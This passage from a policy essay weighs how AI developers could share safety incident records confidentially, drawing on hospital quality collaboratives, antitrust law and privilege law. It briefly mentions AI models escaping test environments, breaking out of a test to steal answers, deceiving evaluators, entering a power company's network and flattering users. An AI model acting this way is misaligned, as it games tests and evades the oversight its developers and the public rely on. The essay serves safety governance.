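Michigan's collaboratives began as a copy of the northern New England group. *Aligning payers and providers around value* (Arora and Aisenbrey, 2015) describes how David Share, a doctor at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, proposed the copy in 1997 with two cardiologists from the University of Michigan. The insurer's executives saw it as an academic exercise and would not spend customers' money on it, so its foundation paid for a pilot.

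The hospitals distrusted the insurer as well as each other. Six agreed to join after many meetings in which Share's side promised that the insurer would not see any individual hospital's results. All 33 eligible hospitals eventually joined this collaborative, which covers procedures to open blocked heart arteries. By 2015, 95% of eligible large hospitals were taking part in the insurer's five most established collaboratives.

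The insurer funds a separate coordinating centre for each collaborative, usually at the University of Michigan. The centre sends each hospital its own results and sends the insurer figures with the hospitals' names removed. Darrell Campbell, who directed the general surgery collaborative, said that the contracts guaranteed this anonymity and that the insurer did not know which hospital was best or worst.

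An insurer has a financial reason to fund this work because it pays for complications. Medical Xpress (2011) reports an estimate that fewer surgical complications saved $20 million a year in Michigan, where the programme cost $5 million to run. Arora and Aisenbrey estimate that five collaboratives saved $597 million statewide between 2008 and 2012, of which Blue Cross received $152 million. Blue Cross still found the work worth funding even though about three-quarters of the savings went to others, including competing insurers. Some of these savings might have happened anyway, since complications were also falling elsewhere.

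Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's *2026 Hospital Pay-for-Performance Program* (2025) offers hospitals a bonus of 5% on top of what the insurer pays them for care. The bonuses total more than $200 million a year, and collaboratives account for 40% of that. A hospital that receives $100 million a year from the insurer could earn a $5 million bonus, including $2 million for collaboratives. If it was eligible for five, each would be worth $400,000, and the hospital would lose that amount by declining an invitation to one that the insurer classes as required. The insurer also reimburses 84% of the estimated cost of extracting the data from patients' records.

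Hospitals must take part and perform well to earn the full bonus. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's *Hospital CQI Performance Index Scorecards* base 30% of an established member's score in the anaesthesia collaborative on participation, such as attending meetings and submitting data on time, and 70% on performance. For one group of newer members, the split is 80% and 20%. The participation rules are strict. Each hospital has two representatives for three main meetings a year, and if the pair miss two of those six attendances between them, the hospital gets no points for the meetings.

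An AI registry could also begin by rewarding complete records and attendance. It should be slower than Michigan to reward results, because a bonus for reporting few incidents would reward developers for weak monitoring.

### Hospitals that stay out, leave or send incomplete records

Hospitals may refuse to join a programme for practical reasons, not because they have something to hide. *Quality improvement strategies for organizational change* (de Groot, Timmermans and colleagues, 2018) studied a Dutch programme to speed up patients' recovery from gynaecological surgery. Seven of the 26 invited hospitals declined, citing heavy workloads, compulsory meetings, the lack of a financial incentive and doubts that the effort would be worthwhile.

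Five of the seven hospitals that did not join let the researchers look at their earlier results. Their patients had stayed in hospital about as long as patients at the hospitals that joined, with an adjusted difference of 0.0 days (interval −0.8 to 0.8). Five hospitals are too few to rule out a modest difference, and the two that refused this study might have been worse. Still, money and staff could address the reasons the hospitals gave.

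Some hospitals also leave. NSQIP had 702 participants in 2022, according to Newswise's *Seventy Eight ACS NSQIP Hospitals Recognized for Achieving Meritorious Outcomes*, so it lost a net 46 in two years. Neither count comes with an explanation. The Illinois hospitals that left NSQIP earlier did so because they found their own collaborative's data easier to act on.

Membership doesn't guarantee complete reporting either. Jacobs and colleagues found only 88% of members' Medicare bypass operations from 2000 in the thoracic surgeons' database. For 2018 they found 98%, with 1,435 of 68,108 operations missing. This is an excellent record, but at the national death rate of 1.8%, about 1,200 of the 68,108 patients would have died, so the missing operations could in theory include every death. There is no sign that hospitals left out deaths in this way, and some of the gap may come from records that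 the researchers failed to match.

The data that hospitals do send are mostly accurate. *Transatlantic analysis of patient profiles and mid-term survival after isolated coronary artery* reports that audits of the database consistently find that more than 95% of entries agree with the medical record.

Collaboratives use conditions of membership to keep their records complete. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's *2025 Hospital Pay-for-Performance Program* (2024) requires hospitals to submit full and accurate data on every case the coordinating centre specifies, cooperate with audits, and show that they use the reports they get back. NSQIP withholds its reports from any hospital that has complete 30-day follow-up for fewer than 80% of its cases.

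### Why AI developers have more to lose

The five northern New England hospitals were rivals, but they were spread across three largely rural states, so many heart patients would have gone to the nearest one whatever its death rate. AI developers, by contrast, sell to the same customers everywhere. Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80% of business deployments, and that most firms building applications on these models keep a backup from another provider. A customer who heard about a bad incident could switch quickly.

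Michigan's hospitals are a better precedent for direct competitors, since they competed with each other and joined anyway. But AI developers are competing to build more capable models, and sharing a safety lesson can help a rival do that, whereas teaching another hospital to prevent kidney damage doesn't help it invent a better operation.

Whether a report reveals how a company trains its models depends on the lesson. A reminder to check that a testing firm has closed the internet connection reveals nothing about training. But in 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. A useful report of that mistake would explain which part of the training caused it, and other developers could use that to learn how OpenAI trains its models.

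Sharing full transcripts also risks distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs to copy some of its abilities. A few dozen incident transcripts would be of little use for this, but several hundred thousand shared test runs might help. Developers may therefore be more willing to pool incidents than all their runs, which would make it harder to calculate incident rates from the registry.

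### The free-rider problem

A free rider benefits from others' contributions without contributing. Suppose developers A and B could each learn something worth 3 from the other's safety records. A developer loses 2 by sending its own records, including staff time, embarrassment and the help it gives a rival. If both can read whatever either sends, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B shares | B withholds |
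|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Developer A is better off withholding whether or not developer B shares, because A gets 3 instead of 1 if B shares and 0 instead of −2 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both withhold and get 0, although each would get 1 if both shared.

A membership rule that lets only contributors read the records changes this, because a developer that withholds then always gets 0. A will now share if it expects B to share, since 1 is better than 0, but it will withhold if it expects B to withhold, since it would lose 2 and gain nothing. Either both share or neither does, so each needs a reason to trust that the other will. Events in the summer of 2026 hint that this matters. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed breaches within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, while Google took almost two months. Anthropic and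 Meta may have acted quickly partly because an admission is less damaging once a rival has made one.

Payment can remove the need for trust. A payment of more than 2 to every developer that shares would make sharing the better choice whatever the other did. With the membership rule in place, the funder could spend much less by promising 2.5 only to a developer that shared while the other withheld. Sharing would then earn A 1 if B shared and 0.5 if B withheld, while withholding would earn it 0 in either case. The same goes for B, so both would share and the funder would pay nothing.

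The effect of a legal duty to report depends on the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Without a membership rule, the expected fine has to exceed 2. If there is a 10% chance that anyone would discover a missing report, the fine has to exceed 20. Audits raise that chance, so a regulator that uses them can set lower fines.

These remedies assume that the coordinating centre can tell whether a developer has shared fully. Suppose a member can leave out its worst incidents without anyone noticing. What it loses by sharing then falls from 2 to 0.5, and what the other member gains from its records falls from 3 to 1. Each member is better off by 1.5 if it does this, whatever the other does, but if both do it, each ends up with 0.5 instead of 1. The registry would then lack the most important records even though every developer had joined.

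The numbers are invented, but the worst incidents are probably both the most embarrassing and the most instructive. Trout and colleagues doubt that any voluntary scheme would persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations, and conclude that governments will have to require some disclosure.

Clinical registries have an advantage in attracting participants. Hospitals mainly want to compare their results with those of others, and they can't get that comparison without sending their data. By contrast, a warning about a faulty test environment is just as useful to an AI developer that has contributed nothing. The registry could refuse to warn non-members, but that would leave the public exposed to a fault that somebody already knew how to fix. It would be better to send urgent warnings to every developer and keep the detailed records and comparisons for contributors.

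### Which developers share now

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had joined its sharing agreement by June 2026, according to its director's evidence to Congress, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). The Future of Life Institute has assessed incident reporting at eight leading developers. Four belong to the Forum (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) and four do not (xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). The Forum does not appear to have named any company for its planned trial of sharing with non-members.

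Chinese developers seem unlikely to be among the first to join. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI, and noted that DeepSeek faces accusations of distilling American models. The Forum's members would hesitate to send sensitive records to a company they suspected of copying their models. Meserole also asked the government to clarify what companies may share under export control law.

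Chinese developers already report some things to their own government. The Future of Life Institute describes 2023 rules requiring them to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities. These rules have little to do with models breaking into computer systems, but Z.ai told the Institute that it had a written emergency plan, a named person in charge of incidents and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies. It may therefore already have many of the staff and procedures that a registry would need. A scheme between governments, such as the one Singapore's prime minister proposed, might suit Chinese companies better than an American industry body.

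Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models. The developers don't see most of those runs, so they can't count them or report what went wrong in them. They could still report on their own tests before release, and cloud companies that host the models could report some of what happened afterwards.

Until recently, even the Forum's members published little about how they would report their own failures. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. Anthropic and OpenAI did publish regular reports on criminals and state-backed groups that had misused their models, but those are easier to write because somebody else is to blame.

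Developers became more open in 2026, when OpenAI published its reporting framework and Anthropic gave detailed accounts of its breaches. This is encouraging, but some of these disclosures followed incidents that outside victims already knew about. Those disclosures are weaker evidence that developers would report a near miss nobody outside the company had noticed.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped that companies would contribute to a shared network of incident records, but after eight years this has not happened in the way he wanted. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he mainly blames the fear that a written record of harm will help someone sue. He notes that many companies do collect bug reports, user complaints and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes but aren't called incident records. A registry might get more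 by asking for these first, though bug reports could also be used in a lawsuit.

### Who could play the insurer's part

An AI registry would cost little by its members' standards. The Forum has already put more than $10 million into security research and evaluations, and the proposed national hub for incident reports would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. A funder would find it harder to compensate developers for the commercial and legal risks of reporting candidly.

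Liability insurers have an interest in incident reporting because they may have to pay for the damage. Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for insurers, say that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under ordinary policies that neither mention it nor charge for it. They want a shared incident database, although insurers tend to keep to themselves data that might help them set better prices. The major cyber insurers formed a joint data service, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that withholding data makes less sense in AI, where it goes out of date within months. Some large brokers have started programmes to share information about AI incidents, but no insurer appears to be paying frontier developers to report.

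A liability insurer would also have less influence than Blue Cross has in Michigan. Blue Cross buys care from hospitals and can pay them more, whereas a liability insurer sells coverage to developers and can usually offer at most a discount. Policies that cover AI currently have limits in the tens of millions of dollars, which Google could easily pay itself.

The insurer would also need to see each company's record to set a price, whereas Blue Cross agreed not to see such records. A developer that expected a candid report to raise its premium would have another reason to withhold information. Trout and colleagues acknowledge evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

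They also suggest that frontier developers might need a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to cover the largest disasters. If one member's disaster raised everyone's premiums, each developer would benefit from making its rivals safer and would lose less overall by sharing information. A mutual for AI developers is still only an idea, but there is a precedent in nuclear power, where specialist insurers employed engineers and inspected plants.

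Cloud providers could require reporting in their contracts with AI developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud services that AI agents run on. But all three also develop AI, so a smaller company would want its reports to go to a neutral coordinating centre rather than to its cloud provider.

Large customers might care enough about AI errors to press developers to take part. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. A group of banks, for example, could agree to buy only from developers that belonged to a registry and passed its audits. The banks should not see the incident counts, though, or developers would have a reason to report fewer incidents than they had.

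Government buyers could set the same condition. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments recognise good private safety standards when they buy AI, and a purchasing rule could include Michigan's requirements for complete data, attendance and audits. No government appears to have required its AI suppliers to join an incident registry. Such a rule would give Anthropic, Google and OpenAI a reason to join if they wanted the contracts, but an American rule would give DeepSeek no reason to join.

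## Could the shared records be kept confidential?

Blue Cross won over Michigan's hospitals partly by promising in its contracts that it would never see any single hospital's results. Such a contract binds only the people who sign it, so it can't stop an injured patient's lawyer or a regulator from demanding the records. American hospitals therefore also rely on laws that keep some of their safety records out of court. AI developers have no such law, and sharing records with direct competitors could also break antitrust law.

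### What the law protects in hospitals

When an operation goes badly, a committee of the hospital's own doctors usually reviews it. Nearly every American state gives the committee's records a privilege, a legal rule that stops people from demanding them or using them in court. The usual justification is that doctors would stop making candid criticisms if they expected them to turn up in a malpractice trial. A federal judge in Washington accepted this reasoning in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a lawsuit over a patient's death, and refused to make the hospital hand over the minutes of its staff reviews.

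State privileges suit a single hospital better than a registry. Their terms differ from state to state, and a hospital that sends its findings to a group in another state may lose the protection. Federal courts also don't have to honour these privileges in cases under federal law. In *Virmani v. Novant Health* (2001), a federal appeals court let a doctor who alleged discrimination see a hospital's reviews of other doctors.

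Congress made some of the safety records that hospitals share confidential in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital signs a contract with a patient safety organization, a body listed by the federal health department. The hospital collects reports and analyses in a dedicated system and sends them to the organization, which studies them alongside those of other hospitals. People suing the hospital can't obtain qualifying material in state or federal court, and neither can licensing boards or people making public-records requests. A judge in a criminal case may release it, but only after checking in private that it contains important evidence of a crime and that the evidence isn't available elsewhere. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly leaks the material can be fined. Health insurers and regulators may not run these organizations.

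The Act doesn't cover medical records, billing records, other original records, or reports that the state requires. If a patient receives the wrong blood, her lawyer can still get the medical record that shows the transfusion and can question the nurse under oath. But the lawyer can't get the analysis in which the hospital's staff concluded that two similar labels had caused the mix-up.

### Where the protection gave way

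Courts in Kentucky and Florida had to decide what happens when a hospital puts a report that the state requires into its protected system.

The Kentucky case, *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), arose from a woman's death after spinal surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital. Her family sought an incident report that a surgical nurse had written in the hospital's protected system. Kentucky required hospitals to keep incident reports, so the state's supreme court held that the family could have the information such a report would normally contain. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the same court softened that rule. A hospital could keep both its protected records and its state-required reports in one system, and judges would not examine the protected files as long as it met its duties to the state. If it didn't, a judge could search those files and extract whatever the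 state had required.

Patients in Florida had a stronger claim, because in 2004 voters had added a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents" to the state constitution. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), a family sought such records after a patient suffered severe brain damage. The hospital argued that federal law protected the reports because they were part of its patient safety system. Florida's supreme court ordered their release, holding that the federal protection did not cover reports required by state law and that the federal Act did not override the voters' amendment.

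Neither ruling exposed everything the hospitals had shared. Both depended on whether the state had required the record, and where the hospital stored it made little difference. An AI registry with a similar privilege would have the same problem wherever a state incident law applied. Developers would need to write the required report and the voluntary analysis as separate documents from the start, because a court would probably order the release of at least part of any document that served both purposes.

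Hospitals value the federal protection, but many do without it. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that it was too early to judge the programme. In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported in *Patient Safety Organizations* that 59% of general hospitals worked with one of the listed organizations. Of those, 97% found it valuable and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent further harm, though these are the hospitals' own opinions. Some hospitals were unsure how far the legal protection went. The northern New England surgeons began pooling their results 18 years before the Act, so a registry can start without a federal privilege. They did have state privileges, though, which AI developers lack.

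### What an AI developer has instead

A developer can ask its lawyers to run an investigation and then claim the privilege for legal advice, but this works poorly for records the company wants to share. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a large data breach, although the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. The bank would have needed such a report for business reasons anyway, and it had given copies to regulators and its accountant. A report that a developer writes for five competitors would be even harder to describe as legal advice.

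An American court rule bars lawyers from using repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, but it doesn't stop them from obtaining documents about those repairs. If an engineer writes "we should have checked the network settings", a victim's lawyer can ask for the note. A near-miss report is more damaging in one respect, because it is written before any accident. If a company reported in January that a connection was open, and a model used the connection in May, the report would show that the company already knew of the danger.

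Developers also take on legal risk when they receive reports. If the registry warns developers about an open connection and one ignores the warning, a later victim can use that warning as evidence that the company knew about the problem. Some lawyers might advise companies not to read its messages, which would defeat the registry's purpose. To prevent this, a legal privilege would have to cover the warnings developers receive as well as the reports they send.

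The coordinating centre would also be a convenient target for subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents. Someone suing one developer could ask the centre for all members' records on the same fault. A judge might narrow the request or forbid the lawyers from publishing what they received. The centre's confidentiality agreement would help it argue for those limits, but would not entitle it to refuse outright.

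Regulators have already asked for this kind of material. CBS News reported in October 2026 (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and had sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received such demands. If a company under investigation has copies of its rivals' reports, a demand for everything it holds on safety incidents could cover those too.

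An American privilege wouldn't bind the European Commission, which can demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and formal investigations may follow. A developer that refused to answer could face a fine. European law limits what officials may do with business secrets, but companies probably fear most that the officials themselves will read the reports.

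Duties to investors also override promises of confidentiality. Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are publicly traded, and since 2023 publicly traded American companies have had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. This rule concerns attacks on a company's own systems, so it may not cover an agent that breaks into somebody else's. But a company that praised its safeguards in public while reporting their failure to the registry could face a claim that it had misled shareholders. Members would also learn information about rivals that could move share prices, and staff who traded on it would risk prosecution for insider trading.

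Public-records law matters mainly if a government body holds the data. Federal law exempts confidential business information, but companies and requesters often argue about what qualifies. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies voluntarily give to agencies. A private non-profit centre would mostly avoid this problem. A centre at a state university, like most of the Michigan centres, might need an exemption from its state's public-records law.

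### Why exchanges between rivals are risky

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", weighing how much the exchange harms competition against how much it helps. Both the government and private parties can sue, and a private party that wins collects three times its losses.

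A registry's antitrust risk depends on what it shares. Telling rivals to check their testing firm's internet connection doesn't restrict competition. Results for an unreleased model are more sensitive, because competitors could learn from them what a company will soon be able to sell. If three developers learned from the registry that none of them was close to a breakthrough, each might feel safe spending less on research, even without an agreement. An agreement to delay a release looks most like an illegal limit on output.

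Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on price competition between engineers by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. That ruling would be a serious obstacle to a joint delay by developers, but a smaller one to a registry that lets members make their own decisions.

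Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* attributes much of the silence between developers to company lawyers' caution. An engineer who finds a flaw that probably affects a rival's model has to ask a lawyer before calling the rival. The answer depends on the facts and takes time, so busy engineers may not ask. This account comes partly from off-the-record remarks by employees, and its authors are not neutral, because they helped shape the 2026 bill that would address the problem. But Meserole's testimony to Congress supports it. He said that antitrust concerns had made the Frontier Model Forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

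In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which made the legal position less clear. AI developers mostly lost general reassurance, since the guidelines' main safe zone covered groups with no more than 20% of a market and would have excluded the leading developers anyway. Companies can still ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but according to Just Security this often takes months. Another law limits damages against research joint ventures that notify the government, but it suits formal contracts better than quick calls between engineers.

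Antitrust law doesn't seem to forbid a registry outright. The Forum's members signed their sharing agreement in 2025 without any exemption. In September 2026, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, and that collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. So far, the law's main effect has probably been to make sharing slower and narrower.

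### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies once had the same worry about warning each other of computer attacks. In 2000 the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies, that it had no plans to challenge an exchange of security information. The companies had agreed not to use the exchange to discuss prices, purchasing or future products. AI developers would find the ban on discussing future products the hardest to accept, since the most useful warnings may concern unreleased models.

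Lawyers kept advising caution, so in April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC jointly declared that antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. But the agencies could speak only for themselves, so their statement did not protect companies from private lawsuits or state claims. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 resolved this by providing that companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange certain information about threats, or help each other, for cybersecurity purposes.

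The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may not have changed much about what was legal, as Just Security concedes, but it gave lawyers a clear text to rely on. It has two weaknesses as a template for AI. It covers attacks and software flaws, and a model that deceives its evaluators doesn't obviously count as either. Congress also wrote it to expire after ten years and let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025. Developers would hesitate to record their worst failures if the legal protection could expire before they were sued.

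### The 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate, and two House members introduced a companion bill. The Act would protect two or more companies that exchange information or assistance about any of six risks. The table lists the risks in shortened form and the kind of registry entry that might qualify under each.

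| Covered risk | Possible registry entry |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | Fake accounts that harvest a model's answers |
| AI gives substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A test in which a model writes working attacks |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure or causes a loss of control over it, with serious effects | An agent that gets into a power company's network |
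| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down | A model that escapes from a test environment |
| AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | A test in which a model speeds up AI research |
| Outsiders could gain unauthorised access to AI, creating such a risk or benefiting one of the four countries | A stolen login that exposes a model's weights |

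The list covers the *potential* for these things, during testing as well as after release, so near misses could qualify. Most of the 2026 breaches probably would too. It is doubtful whether some other useful records would. For example, Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications on a real government site, but nobody lost the ability to stop it. OpenAI's overly flattering update to GPT-4o fits none of the six items on the list. A registry that relied on the bill would have to exclude such cases or accept the ordinary legal risk for them.

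To meet the bill's conditions, companies must share in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill's definition of that phrase allows other purposes to play no more than an insubstantial part. A company that receives information must use it for the same purpose and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. A safety team could meet this condition by keeping the registry's files away from colleagues who plan products, though this would be harder in a small company where the same people do both jobs.

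Rankings of developers by evaluation results fit the exclusive-purpose test less well than incident reports do. A developer that sees its rank among six rivals learns about the market as well as safety, and a court might not consider the market information insubstantial.

The protection for sharing does not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. If a registry's members agreed to stop hiring a testing firm after a run of bad reports, the firm could call that a boycott. The coordinating centre would do better to describe the fault and let each developer decide for itself whom to hire.

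The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued has to show that it more likely than not met the tests of good faith and exclusive purpose. Failing to show this would not make the exchange illegal, and the case would continue under ordinary antitrust law. But to prove its good faith, a company might have to show the court the records it had hoped to keep private.

The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if the companies first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the proposed restriction. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, describes this notice as necessary before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires it only for delays and limits. A registry could therefore exchange records without notifying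 anybody. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law if either the companies failed to prove their defence or the department showed that their actions would probably increase the covered risks overall.

An earlier version gave companies less certainty about their immunity. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed by Representative Bob Latta in June, would have removed companies' immunity if the Justice Department or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill leaves that decision to a court.

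### An antitrust defence is not a privilege

Even if Congress passed the bill as written, it would solve only the antitrust problem. Hugging Face could still sue over a breach and ask for the developer's registry entry. The FTC could still demand documents in a consumer protection case, and shareholders could seek them in a fraud case. The bill would exempt only the notices sent to the Justice Department from public-records law. The table compares the bill with the two older American laws.

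| | Patient safety law (2005) | Cybersecurity sharing law (2015) | AI bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust protection | None | Yes | Yes, if the company proves its case |
| Shared records in other lawsuits | Mostly off limits | Still obtainable, though nobody can sue a company merely for sharing properly | Still obtainable |
| Public-records exemption | For qualifying material | For information shared with the government | For notices to the Justice Department |
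| Fines for leaks | Yes | None | None |

A law closer to the 2005 Act could name a coordinating centre and protect the analyses that developers sent it and the warnings it sent back. It could leave the original logs unprotected, as the 2005 Act does with medical records. A company whose systems an agent had entered could then use the logs to prove what the agent did, but could not obtain the engineers' later discussion of why it happened. No bill before Congress appears to offer this. Moran's bill comes closest, but it protects reports to the government rather than exchanges between developers, and the draft for the SAFE exchange has no safe harbour.

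### The bill's prospects

The sponsors have tried to attach their proposal to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Schiff and Banks submitted it as an amendment on 13 July. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators had not voted on it but could take it up later. The separate bills went to the Senate and House judiciary committees, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) and *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026).

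Reports differ on how far the amendment got. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Kitson wrote more cautiously that the proposal was "said to have been included". The bill itself stalled in the Senate, where Democrats voted in July against opening debate on it because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost, according to a news report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had passed the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress was still negotiating in early December, and the exemption does not appear to have become law.

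Google and several trade and policy groups support the bill. Opponents mostly object to coordinated slowdowns. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety rules and permission to agree on limits to development. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Registry supporters might have more success with a bill that covered only information exchange, not delays.

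Many antitrust specialists would rather not involve Congress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them whether developers should get special protection for agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as a letter reviewing a specific plan. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A registry would need less legal leeway than a coordinated slowdown, so a review letter might be enough. Getting one takes months, but that delay matters less for a permanent institution with fixed rules than for an urgent call between two engineers. The letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, but it would probably reassure the companies' lawyers.

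Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. Their approach depends on an old rule that federal antitrust law doesn't reach conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. The Supreme Court applied the supervision requirement in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), in which an Oregon surgeon accused doctors at a rival clinic of using the hospital's peer review to drive him out. The doctors argued that they were shielded because Oregon law had set up peer review, but the Court disagreed because no state official actually reviewed their decisions. A state such as California would likewise need officials to check what the registry did, and some developers might dislike that oversight more than the antitrust risk.

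### Working out who reported what

Even if no court or regulator saw the records, the members would see each other's. When one of NSQIP's 656 hospitals reads about an unnamed member, there are 655 candidates. In a group of six AI developers, there would be five, and a reader would often need only one more detail to identify the right one. Even without a name, a report of an agent that broke out of a test to steal the answers would have pointed to OpenAI by late July.

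Averages give less protection than they seem to when few developers contribute. Suppose six developers run the same test, and the coordinating centre tells them only that their models misbehaved in 5% of runs on average. The six rates must then add up to 30 percentage points. A developer whose own rate is 2% can subtract it and work out that the other five average 5.6%. If three of those have published rates of 3%, 4% and 5%, the remaining two must average 8%, and once either publishes its rate, the developer can work out the other's. If 656 hospitals averaged 5%, a hospital with a rate of 2% could work out that the rest averaged 5.005%, but not the rate of any one of them.

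Until 2023, the US antitrust agencies said they would not normally challenge a survey of hospitals' prices or costs if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five hospitals contributed to each figure, and none supplied more than a quarter of it. Under the same rule, six AI developers would be enough contributors, but one would probably supply too much of the data. Three companies hold more than 80% of business deployments, so at least one of them would supply more than a quarter of any figure weighted by use.

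Adding random noise to the published figures works well for large groups. Differential privacy is a method for adding enough noise that nobody can tell with much confidence whether a given member's data went into a total. The amount the centre must add depends on how much one member could change the total. If a member might report up to 50 incidents, a common setting would add noise with a standard deviation of about 71. For 656 hospitals averaging 10 incidents each, that is about 1% of the total. For six developers averaging 10 each, it is more than the total of 60, so the published figure would be of little use.

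Cryptography can hide the members' figures from the centre. In a group of six, a developer with 12 incidents would split 12 into six random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 40, −31, 7, 18, −25 and 3, then keep one and send one to each of the other members. The others would do the same with their counts. Each member would then add up its six numbers and announce the sum. The six sums add up to the group's total, but nobody has seen anyone else's count, and a subpoena to the centre would yield no individual counts. However, the subtraction described above would still be possible with the total, and the method can't process a written account of what went wrong or detect a false count.

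Editing is a better remedy for written accounts. The coordinating centre could tell members what to check without describing the incident. "Confirm that your testing firm has cut off internet access" is a complete warning, and any member's report could have prompted it. The centre could hold less urgent reports until it had several of the same kind, then publish them together. A wider membership would also help, since a report from one of 60 developers, testing firms and cloud companies is harder to trace, unless it describes something only a frontier developer could have done.

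NASA protects pilots by returning the part of the report that identifies them, so it no longer has a name to reveal. A registry could delete names on a similar schedule, but it could not then ask the developer further questions, and it would have to stop deleting once it expected a lawsuit. The registry could also let members read full reports only on the centre's own computers, so that a court could demand, or a thief could steal, only one copy instead of seven.

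Six developers may have to give up anonymity among themselves to share the fullest records. The northern New England hospitals largely did, since code numbers can't hide much among 23 surgeons whose teams visit each other's operating rooms. Their arrangement depended on colleagues not using what they saw to win patients. Developers could write a similar promise into their agreement, with a penalty for any member that quoted a rival's report to a customer or a journalist. Six companies can watch each other for breaches more easily than hundreds of hospitals could.

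## Does confidentiality or publication do more for safety?

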